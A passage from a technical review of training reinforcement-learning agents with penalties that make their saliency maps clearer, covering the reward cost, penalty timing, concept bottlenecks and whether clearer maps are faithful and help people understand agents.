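R(x) ≈ R(x*) − (k/2)(x − x*)² and C(x) ≈ C(x*) + c(x − x*)

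The constant k measures how quickly reward falls away from the best setting. Setting the derivative of R − λC to zero gives x − x* = −λc/k, and inserting this shift into the two formulas gives

loss of reward ≈ λ²c²/(2k) and fall in C ≈ λc²/k

Halving the penalty weight λ therefore halves the improvement in the map but cuts the loss of reward to a quarter. A weak penalty thus reduces reward only slightly, even when the agent needs everything it attends to.

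Lowering C by an amount d reduces the agent's reward by kd²/(2c²). For attention to things that don't affect the score, such as a decorative border, k is zero, so the improvement doesn't reduce reward. Wu and colleagues hoped for this case.

The calculation assumes that x* also maximizes the reward that researchers later measure. On new levels, reward may have a nonzero slope s at x*. The shift then changes reward by about −sλc/k, which is proportional to λ and can be a gain or a loss.

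### An agent that needs two objects

A Breakout agent that watches only the ball and the paddle gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let p be the ball's share of its attention and 1 − p the paddle's, and let the reward be 1 − 4(p − 0.6)², which peaks at 1 when p = 0.6. The clarity term is the entropy of the two shares, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The penalty and the reward balance where

8(p − 0.6) = λ ln(p/(1 − p))

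The table shows where an agent that starts at p = 0.6 ends up.

| λ | Share on the ball | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.671 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.657 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.947 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

When λ rises above about 1.16, the balance point disappears and all the attention moves to the ball. Reward falls only slightly until λ is close to that value, so a developer who raises λ in large steps could ruin the agent without first seeing a noticeable drop in reward.

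The penalties that barely reduce reward also do little to sharpen the map. At λ = 0.5, the map's entropy is only 2% lower than without a penalty. The agent needs both objects, so its map can become much sharper only if it leaves out one of them.

With a small change to the example, the penalty raises reward on new levels. Suppose the best share on new levels is 0.7, so the reward there is 1 − 4(p − 0.7)². An agent trained without a penalty scores 0.96 on these levels, while one trained with λ = 1 scores 0.999, even though its training reward is lower.

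The example has one adjustable number and a smooth reward, while a real network has millions of weights and a score that may not change at all until the agent suddenly misses a ball. PPO and Q-learning also minimise losses that are only proxies for reward, so these values of λ do not apply to real agents. The example also assumes that the relation between reward and p is known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn it by playing.

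### When the penalty starts

An agent gathers its own training data, whereas a classifier sees the same examples whatever its weights are. A clarity penalty applied early in training can therefore fix the agent's attention on one object before it has played well enough to learn how much another object affects reward. If it then never acts on the second object, its experience contains little that could correct the mistake.

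Even without this effect, the final reward can depend on when the penalty is switched on. At λ = 1, the two-object agent settles at p = 0.715 if it starts anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.94, but collapses to p = 1 if it starts higher. An agent whose attention starts at p = 0.95 therefore ends with a reward of 0.36, but the same agent ends with 0.947 if the penalty stays off until p reaches 0.6.

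Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of timing for a different penalty. They trained simulated robots to move smoothly by penalising the squared difference between the actions for consecutive observations. In their method, CATS, the penalty's weight rises steadily from zero to λ during training. They compared CATS with a constant weight of λ and a constant weight of λ/2, which equals the average weight in CATS. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

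| Algorithm and robot | No penalty | λ/2 throughout | λ throughout | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Ant | 3,656 | 3,129 | 2,572 | 4,251 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,656 | 2,807 | 2,893 | 3,046 |
| SAC, Walker | 4,189 | 4,465 | 4,362 | 4,714 |
| PPO, Ant | 1,411 | 3,024 | 2,973 | 2,973 |
| PPO, Hopper | 2,658 | 2,784 | 2,664 | 3,002 |
| PPO, Walker | 3,510 | 3,777 | 3,188 | 4,071 |

With SAC, the Ant agent lost 30% of its return when the full penalty applied from the start, but none when the penalty was phased in gradually. The agent trained with the gradual penalty moved less smoothly than the one trained with the full penalty throughout. It moved about as smoothly as the agent trained with half the penalty, but its return was much higher, so the timing of the penalty affected return separately from its strength. Most of the other differences between schedules are small compared with the variation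 between runs. With PPO, every version of the penalty roughly doubled the Ant agent's return, so applying it early is not always harmful.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that an agent discovers rewarding behaviour more easily while the constraint is still weak. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for a clarity term.

The same experiments suggest that a penalty lowers the return less if it restricts the policy less. The CATS penalty compares only consecutive observations, while LipsNet++, a rival method, penalises the policy's sensitivity to any small change in its input, much as a uniform gradient penalty does. With PPO, LipsNet++ lowered the return in four of five tasks, for example from 3,510 to 2,344 for Walker. With SAC, it lowered the return in only two tasks, and only slightly. By analogy, a selective gradient penalty like DIGR's should lower the return less than a uniform one,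 though the robots in these experiments observe their own state rather than images.

Some terms may be better applied early. The focus-pooling loss for robots, which fades out early in training, guides where the network looks, and this guidance is most useful when the network has learned little. An entropy penalty doesn't provide this guidance, so the case for starting it late is stronger.

### Protecting the reward

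Policy distillation, as in DIGR, avoids the problem of early exploration because the teacher has learned what matters before the penalty applies. However, copying doesn't reward the student for playing better than the teacher. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses distillation to turn a complex policy into a simpler, interpretable one. It derives a lower bound on the simpler policy's performance relative to the original and trains the simpler policy to raise that bound, which focuses the copying on the states that matter most for reward.

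Gradient surgery (PCGrad), which DIGR also uses, works on each training step. Let u be the change to the weights that most improves the main objective and v the change that most improves clarity. If u·v is negative, the two conflict, and PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

u′ = u − (u·v/‖v‖²)v and v′ = v − (u·v/‖u‖²)u

For a network with two weights, let u = (1, 0) be the update for the main objective and v = (−1, 1) the update for clarity. Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the main objective. Surgery changes them to u′ = (0.5, 0.5) and v′ = (0, 1), and the new sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both objectives. A developer who puts reward first could correct only v. The sum would then be (1, 1), which makes as much progress on the main objective as u alone but leaves clarity unchanged.

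The method needs more than one direction to move in. In the two-object example, reward and entropy pull p in opposite directions everywhere between 0.6 and 1, so surgery on p reduces both changes to zero. Training then stops wherever p is, for example at p = 0.8 with a reward of 0.84. Real networks have many more directions, but each batch of frames gives only a noisy estimate of u, so a step that seems harmless can still lower the reward.

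A constraint on reward replaces the choice of λ with a decision about how much reward to give up:

minimise C subject to R ≥ R_min

Training can enforce the minimum reward by raising λ while the agent's reward is above it and lowering λ when the reward falls below it. If the two-object agent may lose 1% of its reward, p moves to 0.65 and the entropy falls to 0.647. The corresponding λ is 0.646, but the developer doesn't need to work that out. The developer does need a reference score from an agent trained without the clarity term to set the minimum, and enough test games to tell a real drop in reward from bad luck.

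None of the saliency methods described so far uses such a constraint, but researchers do something similar with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) enlarges the tree only when this would raise the policy's estimated future reward by a sufficient amount. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) instead simplifies a finished tree and measures the policy's return by running it again for each proposed edit.

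### Concept bottlenecks and decision trees

Other ways of making agents interpretable may also reduce their reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that make an understandable copy of an already trained agent.

A concept-bottleneck policy first turns the image into a few statements that people can understand, such as "the ball is moving left", and then chooses an action from these statements alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives its loss as

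L = L_RL + λ·L_C

where L_C is the error in predicting the concepts. It has the same form as a loss with a clarity term, but much of the cost comes from the bottleneck itself, because the policy loses any information that the concepts do not express.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) measured reward on a scale from 0 to 100. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, two concepts limited the score to 38, while three concepts predicted with 95% accuracy allowed a score of 77. In the grid world MiniGrid, the same accuracy was enough for a score of 93, so the amount of reward lost depends heavily on the task.

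Raman and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss in value, 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest difference in Q-value between two states that the concepts do not distinguish and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value cannot exceed 100, so the limit is uninformative in this case. It is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting the loss.

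*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), which is unrelated to the robot design PRISM, reports no measurable loss of reward in Go on a 7 × 7 board. The method groups a finished agent's features into 64 concepts and trains a new policy that receives only the current concept. With PPO, this policy won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. However, the opponent was too weak for these results to show much, since a policy that made the same choice in every position won 97.2%. In Breakout, a policy trained the same way played no better than at random. A single label from a short list can hardly record the positions of both the ball and the paddle.

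Agents might lose less reward when their concepts describe relations between objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) uses such concepts and reports competitive performance. The measured loss also depends on the baseline. *LICORICE* (2024) compares its agents with PPO agents that receive the true concepts, which measures the reward lost by predicting concepts imperfectly but not the reward lost by having a bottleneck.

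*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced tree regularisation for supervised learning. The method keeps the full network but penalises it for being hard to imitate with a small decision tree. During training, a program fits a tree to the network's predictions and measures the average number of tests the tree applies to each example. This average has no usable derivative, so a second network learns to estimate it from the first network's weights, and the estimate serves as the penalty.

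Wu and colleagues found that on two artificial tasks, this penalty gave better predictions than ordinary weight penalties when the trees had to be small. For problems too complex for one small tree, they penalise the network separately in different regions of the data, such as different hospital units, so that each region can have its own simple tree.

Reward can fall abruptly as the penalty is strengthened. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a tree-shaped policy for maintaining bridges and penalizes the size of the tree's weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.01, performance held up, and pruning reduced the policy to one simple rule. Its average life-cycle cost over 1,000 simulated episodes was 1,594, comparable to that of a complex neural network. At λ = 0.1, performance fell drastically. The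 two-object agent also went from losing almost no reward to collapsing when its clarity term was strengthened about tenfold.

### Reported changes in reward

The table gives one result for each main method of making maps clearer. The percentages are relative changes in average scores, except for the two versions of FLS, where they are medians over six games.

| Method | Change in reward | Comparison |
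|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty on attention | No clear loss | λ = 0, Atari |
| Sparse FLS | +19% | No attention layer, Atari |
| Dense FLS | −37% | No attention layer, Atari |
| i-DQN, reconstruction weight × 10 | −45% | Original weight, Ms. Pac-Man |
| TaskSense | −9% | DreamerV3, plain backgrounds |
| DIGR | Little change | Its teacher, three tasks |
| SGQN, consistency loss | −0.2% | Prediction loss alone, training scene |
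| SRCP, masked predictions | +29% | λ = 0, walker tasks |
| GABRIL | +13% | Behaviour cloning, Atari |
| AutoFocus-IL | +31% | Behaviour cloning, known driving routes |
| Gaze loss in a vision-language-action model | +11% | Same model without it, LIBERO-Spatial |
| Attention module matched to human marks | No usable policy | Five games |
| SSINet and VisionMask | 0 | The agent does not change |
| Spatial softmax pooling | +27% | No pooling, three robot tasks |

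These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the baselines range from simple imitation, which leaves much room for improvement, to an agent that already has most of the method. The same loss can also produce very different figures, as the coverage-based gaze loss did with two sets of recordings. The choice of test matters as much, since SGQN's figure would be far higher on unfamiliar backgrounds.

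In several comparisons, the networks also differ in more than their saliency maps. Sum-pooling shrinks the layers that follow it, so Dense FLS has 280,358 parameters, compared with 1,686,693 for the network without attention. Part of the 37% drop may therefore come from the smaller network.

None of these experiments used enough training runs to detect a 1% or 2% drop in reward. The i-DQN result comes from three runs and the FLS results from five per game. Ahn and colleagues used ten, and their 95% confidence interval for the Ant agent trained with SAC and no penalty was still 3,656 ± 675, or 18% in either direction.

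## Whether a clearer map is truthful and useful

An agent trained with a clarity term can keep its full score and still have a misleading saliency map. Sceptics doubted the maps of ordinary agents for the same reason. Their objections also apply to agents trained for clarity, and this training raises another objection because it rewards maps that look clear.

### Claims that rest on maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers that cite the main saliency methods for agents. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps to explain what an agent did, making 46 claims in total. They interpreted the bright areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and also proposed a reason for its behaviour in 40. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

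Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara. Their pictures suggested that an agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent carried on without eating it. *Free-Lunch Saliency* tested none of its four claims this way, including the claim that a Breakout agent sees shooting through a finished tunnel in the bricks as a good strategy.

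Some claims based on saliency maps cannot be settled by experiment. One paper said that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that nothing could show this to be false. They recommend that a claim name the object that is bright on the map, what the agent has learned about it and the resulting behaviour, so that an experimenter can change the object and check the prediction.

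### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Perturbation maps are made by blurring or covering pixels, which often produces an image the game could never display. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter place every object. Each change has to preserve the concept being tested. For example, a tunnel remains a tunnel when it is shifted sideways, but moving the player may change several things at once.

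They trained agents with the A2C algorithm on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game with enemies. For each changed state, they drew gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps, which are made by covering one whole object at a time. They tested three claims.

Experiments by Atrey and colleagues refute the claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels in general. Saliency maps seem to support the claim because they are often bright around a tunnel. If it were true, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways, and the saliency on the tunnel became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them, because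 the network's fully connected layers treat each position separately.

**Amidar agents use the displayed score as a guide.** In the saliency maps, the score was often as bright as the player's own character, perhaps because the agent had learned which move goes with which score. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the display: resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Over the first 1,000 steps of 50 games, all four changes affected the reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency on the score stayed almost the same.

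For object maps, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

This experiment partly supports the map. The map highlighted the score, and changing the score changed how the agent played, so the agent did depend on it. But the score was equally bright on the map whether the agent played well or died early, so the map could not show how the agent used the score.

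The claim that Amidar agents watch enemies that come close is based on nearby enemies looking brighter to people viewing the maps. If it is right, an enemy's distance and its brightness should be negatively correlated. On object maps, the correlations over 1,000 frames ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, and all five were close to zero when the researchers moved the enemies. Perturbation maps support the claim slightly more than the paper's summary suggests. On those maps, all five correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32, but only one enemy still showed a significant effect (−0.13) when the researchers moved the enemies.

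Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration, and that researchers can use them to form a hypothesis but not to confirm it. Their experiments show that a claim can look obvious on the map and still be wrong. The experiments cover only one algorithm and two games, so they do not show how often such claims are wrong.

Beylier and colleagues accept this criticism. Besides the experiment with recoloured bricks, they trained agents on versions of Pong with a second ball. Hitting the second ball earned no reward in one version and a reward in another. They gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes played it.

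The maps therefore predicted behaviour when the researchers added up saliency over whole objects and many frames. A map can be a fair guide to which objects matter even if it is a poor guide to why they matter, so this result is compatible with the failures in Breakout and Amidar, where the claims were about what the agent had learned to do with an object.

### Randomising the network

An easier check, which needs no control over the game, is to randomise the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and see whether the saliency map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this check and found that maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation barely did until the randomisation reached the lower layers. This matters for SGQN because it takes its masks from guided backpropagation.

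Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran the check on agents that play Pacman. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output value among the neurons of the layer below and continues layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, the usual rule gives them 75% and 25% of the neuron's value. To make the maps more selective, Huber and colleagues gave the whole value to the larger contributor in most of the convolutional layers. The map is sharper because it leaves out the smaller contributor, which still affects the agent.

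Across 1,000 frames, the maps changed as more layers were randomized, so they reflect what the network has learned. But randomizing the fully connected layers, which turn the features into Q-values for each action, changed the maps too little. The maps therefore do not separate the reasons for one action from those for another.

Built-in attention maps fail this part of the check by design. In FLS, the attention module comes before the fully connected layers, so randomising those layers makes the agent's actions random but leaves the attention map for any given frame unchanged. The map shows only which features the network passes to the later layers, which then determine the action.

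A clarity term can also make the randomisation check too easy to pass. If an attention layer was trained with a gaze loss, randomising that layer will destroy its human-looking map whether or not the policy used the regions the map highlights. Passing the check then shows only that training produced the map, which was already known.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain the decisions of models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that assign a weight to each word. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient measures of importance. For many texts, they also found very different weights that barely changed the prediction. They concluded that a picture of the weights cannot be assumed to show why a model made its prediction.

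In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They said a fair alternative would be a complete network that produces such weights for every text, which is harder to find. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Bastings and Filippova (2020) later argued that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, since these were designed for this.

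Both sides of the dispute apply to agents trained with a penalty on spread-out attention. The features for one word can carry information about its neighbours, much as one cell of an agent's attention map covers a whole window of the screen. A simple check for agents, based on the experiment by Jain and Wallace, is to keep the network fixed, replace its attention weights with uniform ones and count how many actions change. If few do, the peaks on the map had little effect on the decisions.

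### What the ordinary loss leaves open

The ordinary loss does not fully determine an agent's gradient map, so a clarity term can change the map without changing how the agent plays. Suppose one adds the same function g of the state to every action's Q-value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + g(s)

The action with the highest Q-value stays the same, but the gradient at each pixel becomes

∂Q′/∂xᵢ = ∂Q/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ

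Since g can be any function, its gradient can add a highlight anywhere on the saliency map or cancel an existing one. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2021) makes the corresponding argument for classifiers, whose class probabilities stay the same when the same amount is added to every score.

For example, suppose an agent has two moves, with Q(left) = 3x₁ + x₂ and Q(right) = x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ shows the ball, x₂ the paddle and x₃ a border whose brightness is always 0.6. When x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the Q-values are 1.9 and 1.3, so the agent moves left. The table compares this agent with three altered versions that make the same move as the original on every frame the game can show. The maps list the gradient magnitudes at x₁, x₂ and x₃.

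| Agent | Map of Q(left) | Map of Q(left) − Q(right) | Move if the border darkens to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Left |
| 3x₁ subtracted from both Q-values | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Left |
| 5(x₃ − 0.6) added to both | 3, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 0 | Left |
| 5(x₃ − 0.6) added to Q(left) only | 3, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 5 | Right |

The second agent's map of Q(left) no longer shows the ball, although the agent's choice depends on the ball as much as before. The third and fourth agents have the same map of Q(left), but only the fourth changes its move when the border darkens.

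A map of the difference between two Q-values handles all four agents correctly, because anything added to both cancels out. Some existing maps have the same advantage. Puri and colleagues' method first converts the Q-values into relative preferences, and DIGR differentiates the action probabilities, so adding the same amount to every action's score affects neither. Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation formula uses the raw action scores, so such a shift can change its map.

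A difference map still isn't fixed by the agent's choices. Let D be the difference between the two Q-values. The greedy choice depends only on whether D is positive, so multiplying D by any positive function c(s) changes no move. The gradient, however, becomes

∇(cD) = c∇D + D∇c

When the two Q-values are equal, D is zero and the second term vanishes, so the map keeps its proportions. The further apart the Q-values are, the more the second term can distort the map. Difference maps are therefore most reliable when the Q-values are close.

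The training algorithm removes some of this freedom. Q-learning trains each Q-value to match the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, where γ is the discount factor. Adding g to every Q-value changes the error in this match by γg(s′) − g(s). If the ball's pixel brightens from 0.5 to 0.6 and γ = 0.99, subtracting 3x₁ changes the error by about 0.28, so the ordinary loss penalizes hiding the ball. The border term is zero on every frame, so the loss doesn't penalize it. In PPO, adding the same amount to all the action scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the policy's loss doesn't penalize any such shift.

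Training with a clarity term favours any change that lowers that term, including changes that affect only the map. The term can therefore push training towards a tidy but misleading map, which could otherwise arise only by chance. Further training has changed the explanations of image classifiers with little loss of accuracy.

The same concern applies when researchers score a method on what its loss trains. An entropy penalty lowers entropy, a gaze loss makes a map resemble gaze, and DIGR's main test partly measures the saliency that its loss removes. Such scores show that the optimiser worked, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness, just as a score on training examples is weak evidence of performance on new ones. A better measure is one that was not in the training loss and that training could not easily improve by accident.

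### Terms that change the agent

A map can also become clearer because the agent has changed. The fourth agent in the table depends on the border, and its difference map correctly marks it. If a penalty removes the border term from Q(left), the map becomes clearer and stays as faithful as before. The agent also improves, because it no longer changes its move when the border darkens.

Some clarity terms are more likely than others to produce a truthful map. The consistency losses in SGQN and EXPAND run the network on images with the background hidden or blurred, and penalize the agent if it still reacts to those changes. A gradient penalty covers only very small changes to the image. An entropy penalty on attention involves no changes to the image, and later layers can amplify features that received little attention. A gaze loss on a summary of the activations is even less directly connected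 to the agent's decision.

SGQN's high scores on unfamiliar backgrounds are the best evidence that a clarity term can change what information an agent uses, although better play in general and training on altered images may explain part of those scores. The evidence is also indirect, because the videos replace only certain parts of the scene, and an agent could ignore those parts but still depend on something irrelevant elsewhere in the scene. A good score on new backgrounds is also weak evidence that the map is right on any particular frame.

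### A test with a planted cue

An experiment could separate a clarity term that changes the agent from one that changes only its map. It would combine checks that researchers have mostly used one at a time:

1. **Plant a false cue.** Train some agents with hint pixels like those of Greydanus and colleagues, which reveal a good move, and others with random hint pixels. Train half of each group with the clarity term. Choose the position of the hints after fixing the details of the term, so that nobody can tune it to them.
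2. **Measure dependence directly.** Scramble the hints on recorded frames and count how often the agent chooses a different action.
3. **Draw two maps.** Use the kind of map that the clarity term trained and another kind that it did not, and measure how much saliency falls on the hints in each.
4. **Change real objects in the game.** Remove an enemy or move the ball, as Atrey and colleagues did, and check whether the objects that affect the agent most are also the brightest.
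5. **Randomise.** Replace the weights of the layers nearest the decision. Also train an agent with the clarity term but with random rewards. If its map looks just as convincing, the clarity comes from the term and not from anything the agent has learned about the game.

The table gives invented results for agents trained with useful hints.

| Agent | Saliency on hints, trained kind of map | Saliency on hints, other kind | Actions changed by scrambling |
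|---|---|---|---|
| No clarity term | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Term that changes the agent | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Term that changes only the map | 1% | 24% | 39% |

The second and third agents have equally clean maps of the type used in training, and only the other columns show that the third still relies on the hints. The last column matters most because two saliency methods can miss the same thing. The agents with random hints show how many actions change when an agent has no reason to use the hints.

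Researchers could use the same agents to test whether a map helps people detect the cue. A participant would see only the maps and judge whether each agent relies on the hints. With 20 agents, ten of each kind, a person who guesses each time has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the clarity term lowers the number of correct answers while the agents still depend on the hints, it has made the maps worse for their most important purpose.

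Parts of this test have been done. GABRIL's experiments included a planted indicator and measured the loss of reward, but not how bright the indicator was on the maps. Beylier and colleagues recoloured objects and compared several saliency methods, but their agents were trained without clarity terms. No study seems to have combined the steps for an agent trained to have clear maps.

### Whether maps help people understand agents

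A faithful map is only useful if people draw the right conclusions from it. The best result for saliency maps comes from a survey in which Greydanus and colleagues asked students about two Breakout agents, one of which was trained with hint pixels. Without maps, 67.7% thought that this agent was following the ball. With maps, 67.7% correctly said that it was attending to the hint pixels. This was an easy case because nothing else happens where the hint pixels were.

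Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that object maps and plain screenshots equally helped people predict what a Pacman agent would do.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four objects to attack. They predicted each of its 14 choices before seeing it. One group got no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

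People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of the maps was marginal (p = 0.086). The two explanations helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen maps. All eight who noticed that it expected penalties for harming its allies, even when attacking enemies, had seen reward bars.

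Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the next move. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Clearer maps might take less effort to read, but the saliency group would still have five of them to read.

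The Pacman study by Huber and colleagues also compared maps with another aid, choosing which moments to show. They trained one agent on the normal score, one on points only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short videos of the agents at either random moments or important ones, where the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values was large. Half the participants in each condition also saw the selective LRP maps.

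Participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent. They then compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf.

| Videos | Score for choosing objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.5 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important moments helped more than adding maps. None of the improvements from maps was statistically significant, although the rise from 54% to 65% came close (p = 0.062). When the videos showed random moments, people who saw maps were worse at choosing objects, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so did not report whether this drop was significant. Maps seemed to help people describe a strategy in their own words when the videos showed important moments. The average score rose from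 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people realised that the agent relied on what was close to Pacman.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers, and some found the highlights useless or hard to follow in a moving video. In the comparison task, the 17 participants with substantial AI experience did better with maps than without, but each condition had only four or five of them.

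*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal. Those who saw maps made with SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues, consistently mistook the goal for a different one. The study's explanation is that a map works only if people and the network agree on which features matter for a given goal. In the chess experiment by Puri and colleagues, SARFA's maps had helped players find good moves. Those players knew the goal and could check a highlighted piece against the rules, which people can't do when they have to infer the goal from the highlights.

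If an agent watches the ghosts in order to hunt them, but a person assumes it wants to avoid them, a saliency map that highlights the ghosts more clearly will make the person more confident in that mistake. The reward bars in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues address this problem because they show what the agent expects to gain.

Reward bars also require a change to the network, which has to predict each type of reward separately. In a driving task, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that this change left the average reward in the same range. Reward bars have already helped people in an experiment, so they are an alternative to clarity terms for developers who are willing to change an agent to make it easier to understand. Another alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have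 to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Saulières notes that research on agents has produced relatively few of these.

### Clarity terms and human readers

These studies all tested post-hoc maps of agents trained in the ordinary way, and no published study seems to have tested maps from an agent trained with a clarity term. The selective maps in the Pacman study come closest, since Huber and colleagues designed them to be easier to read, but the added clarity came from the formula used to compute the maps.

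In their pilot studies, an agent spread its attention over many areas because it had not yet learned which information was important. Some people thought the agent was good because they assumed it was considering more information. A diffuse map can therefore be a useful sign that an agent is unfinished, once people know how to read it. An entropy penalty could remove this sign by concentrating a bad agent's attention as much as a good one's.

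Testing a clarity term on people is also harder than testing a new way of drawing maps, because the term changes the agent as well as the map. Suppose people correctly predict 50% of an ordinary agent's moves without a map and 55% with one. For an agent trained with a clarity term, they predict 60% without a map and 65% with one. A map adds five percentage points for either agent, and the second agent is ten points more predictable with or without a map. A researcher who compared only the two groups with maps could mistake that ten-point difference for an effect of the clearer map.

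A proper study needs all four groups and has to compare the map's benefit between the two agents. Detecting a difference between two benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting a single benefit of the same size. Anderson and colleagues had 124 participants and found only a marginal effect of maps, so a study of clarity terms would probably need at least 500.
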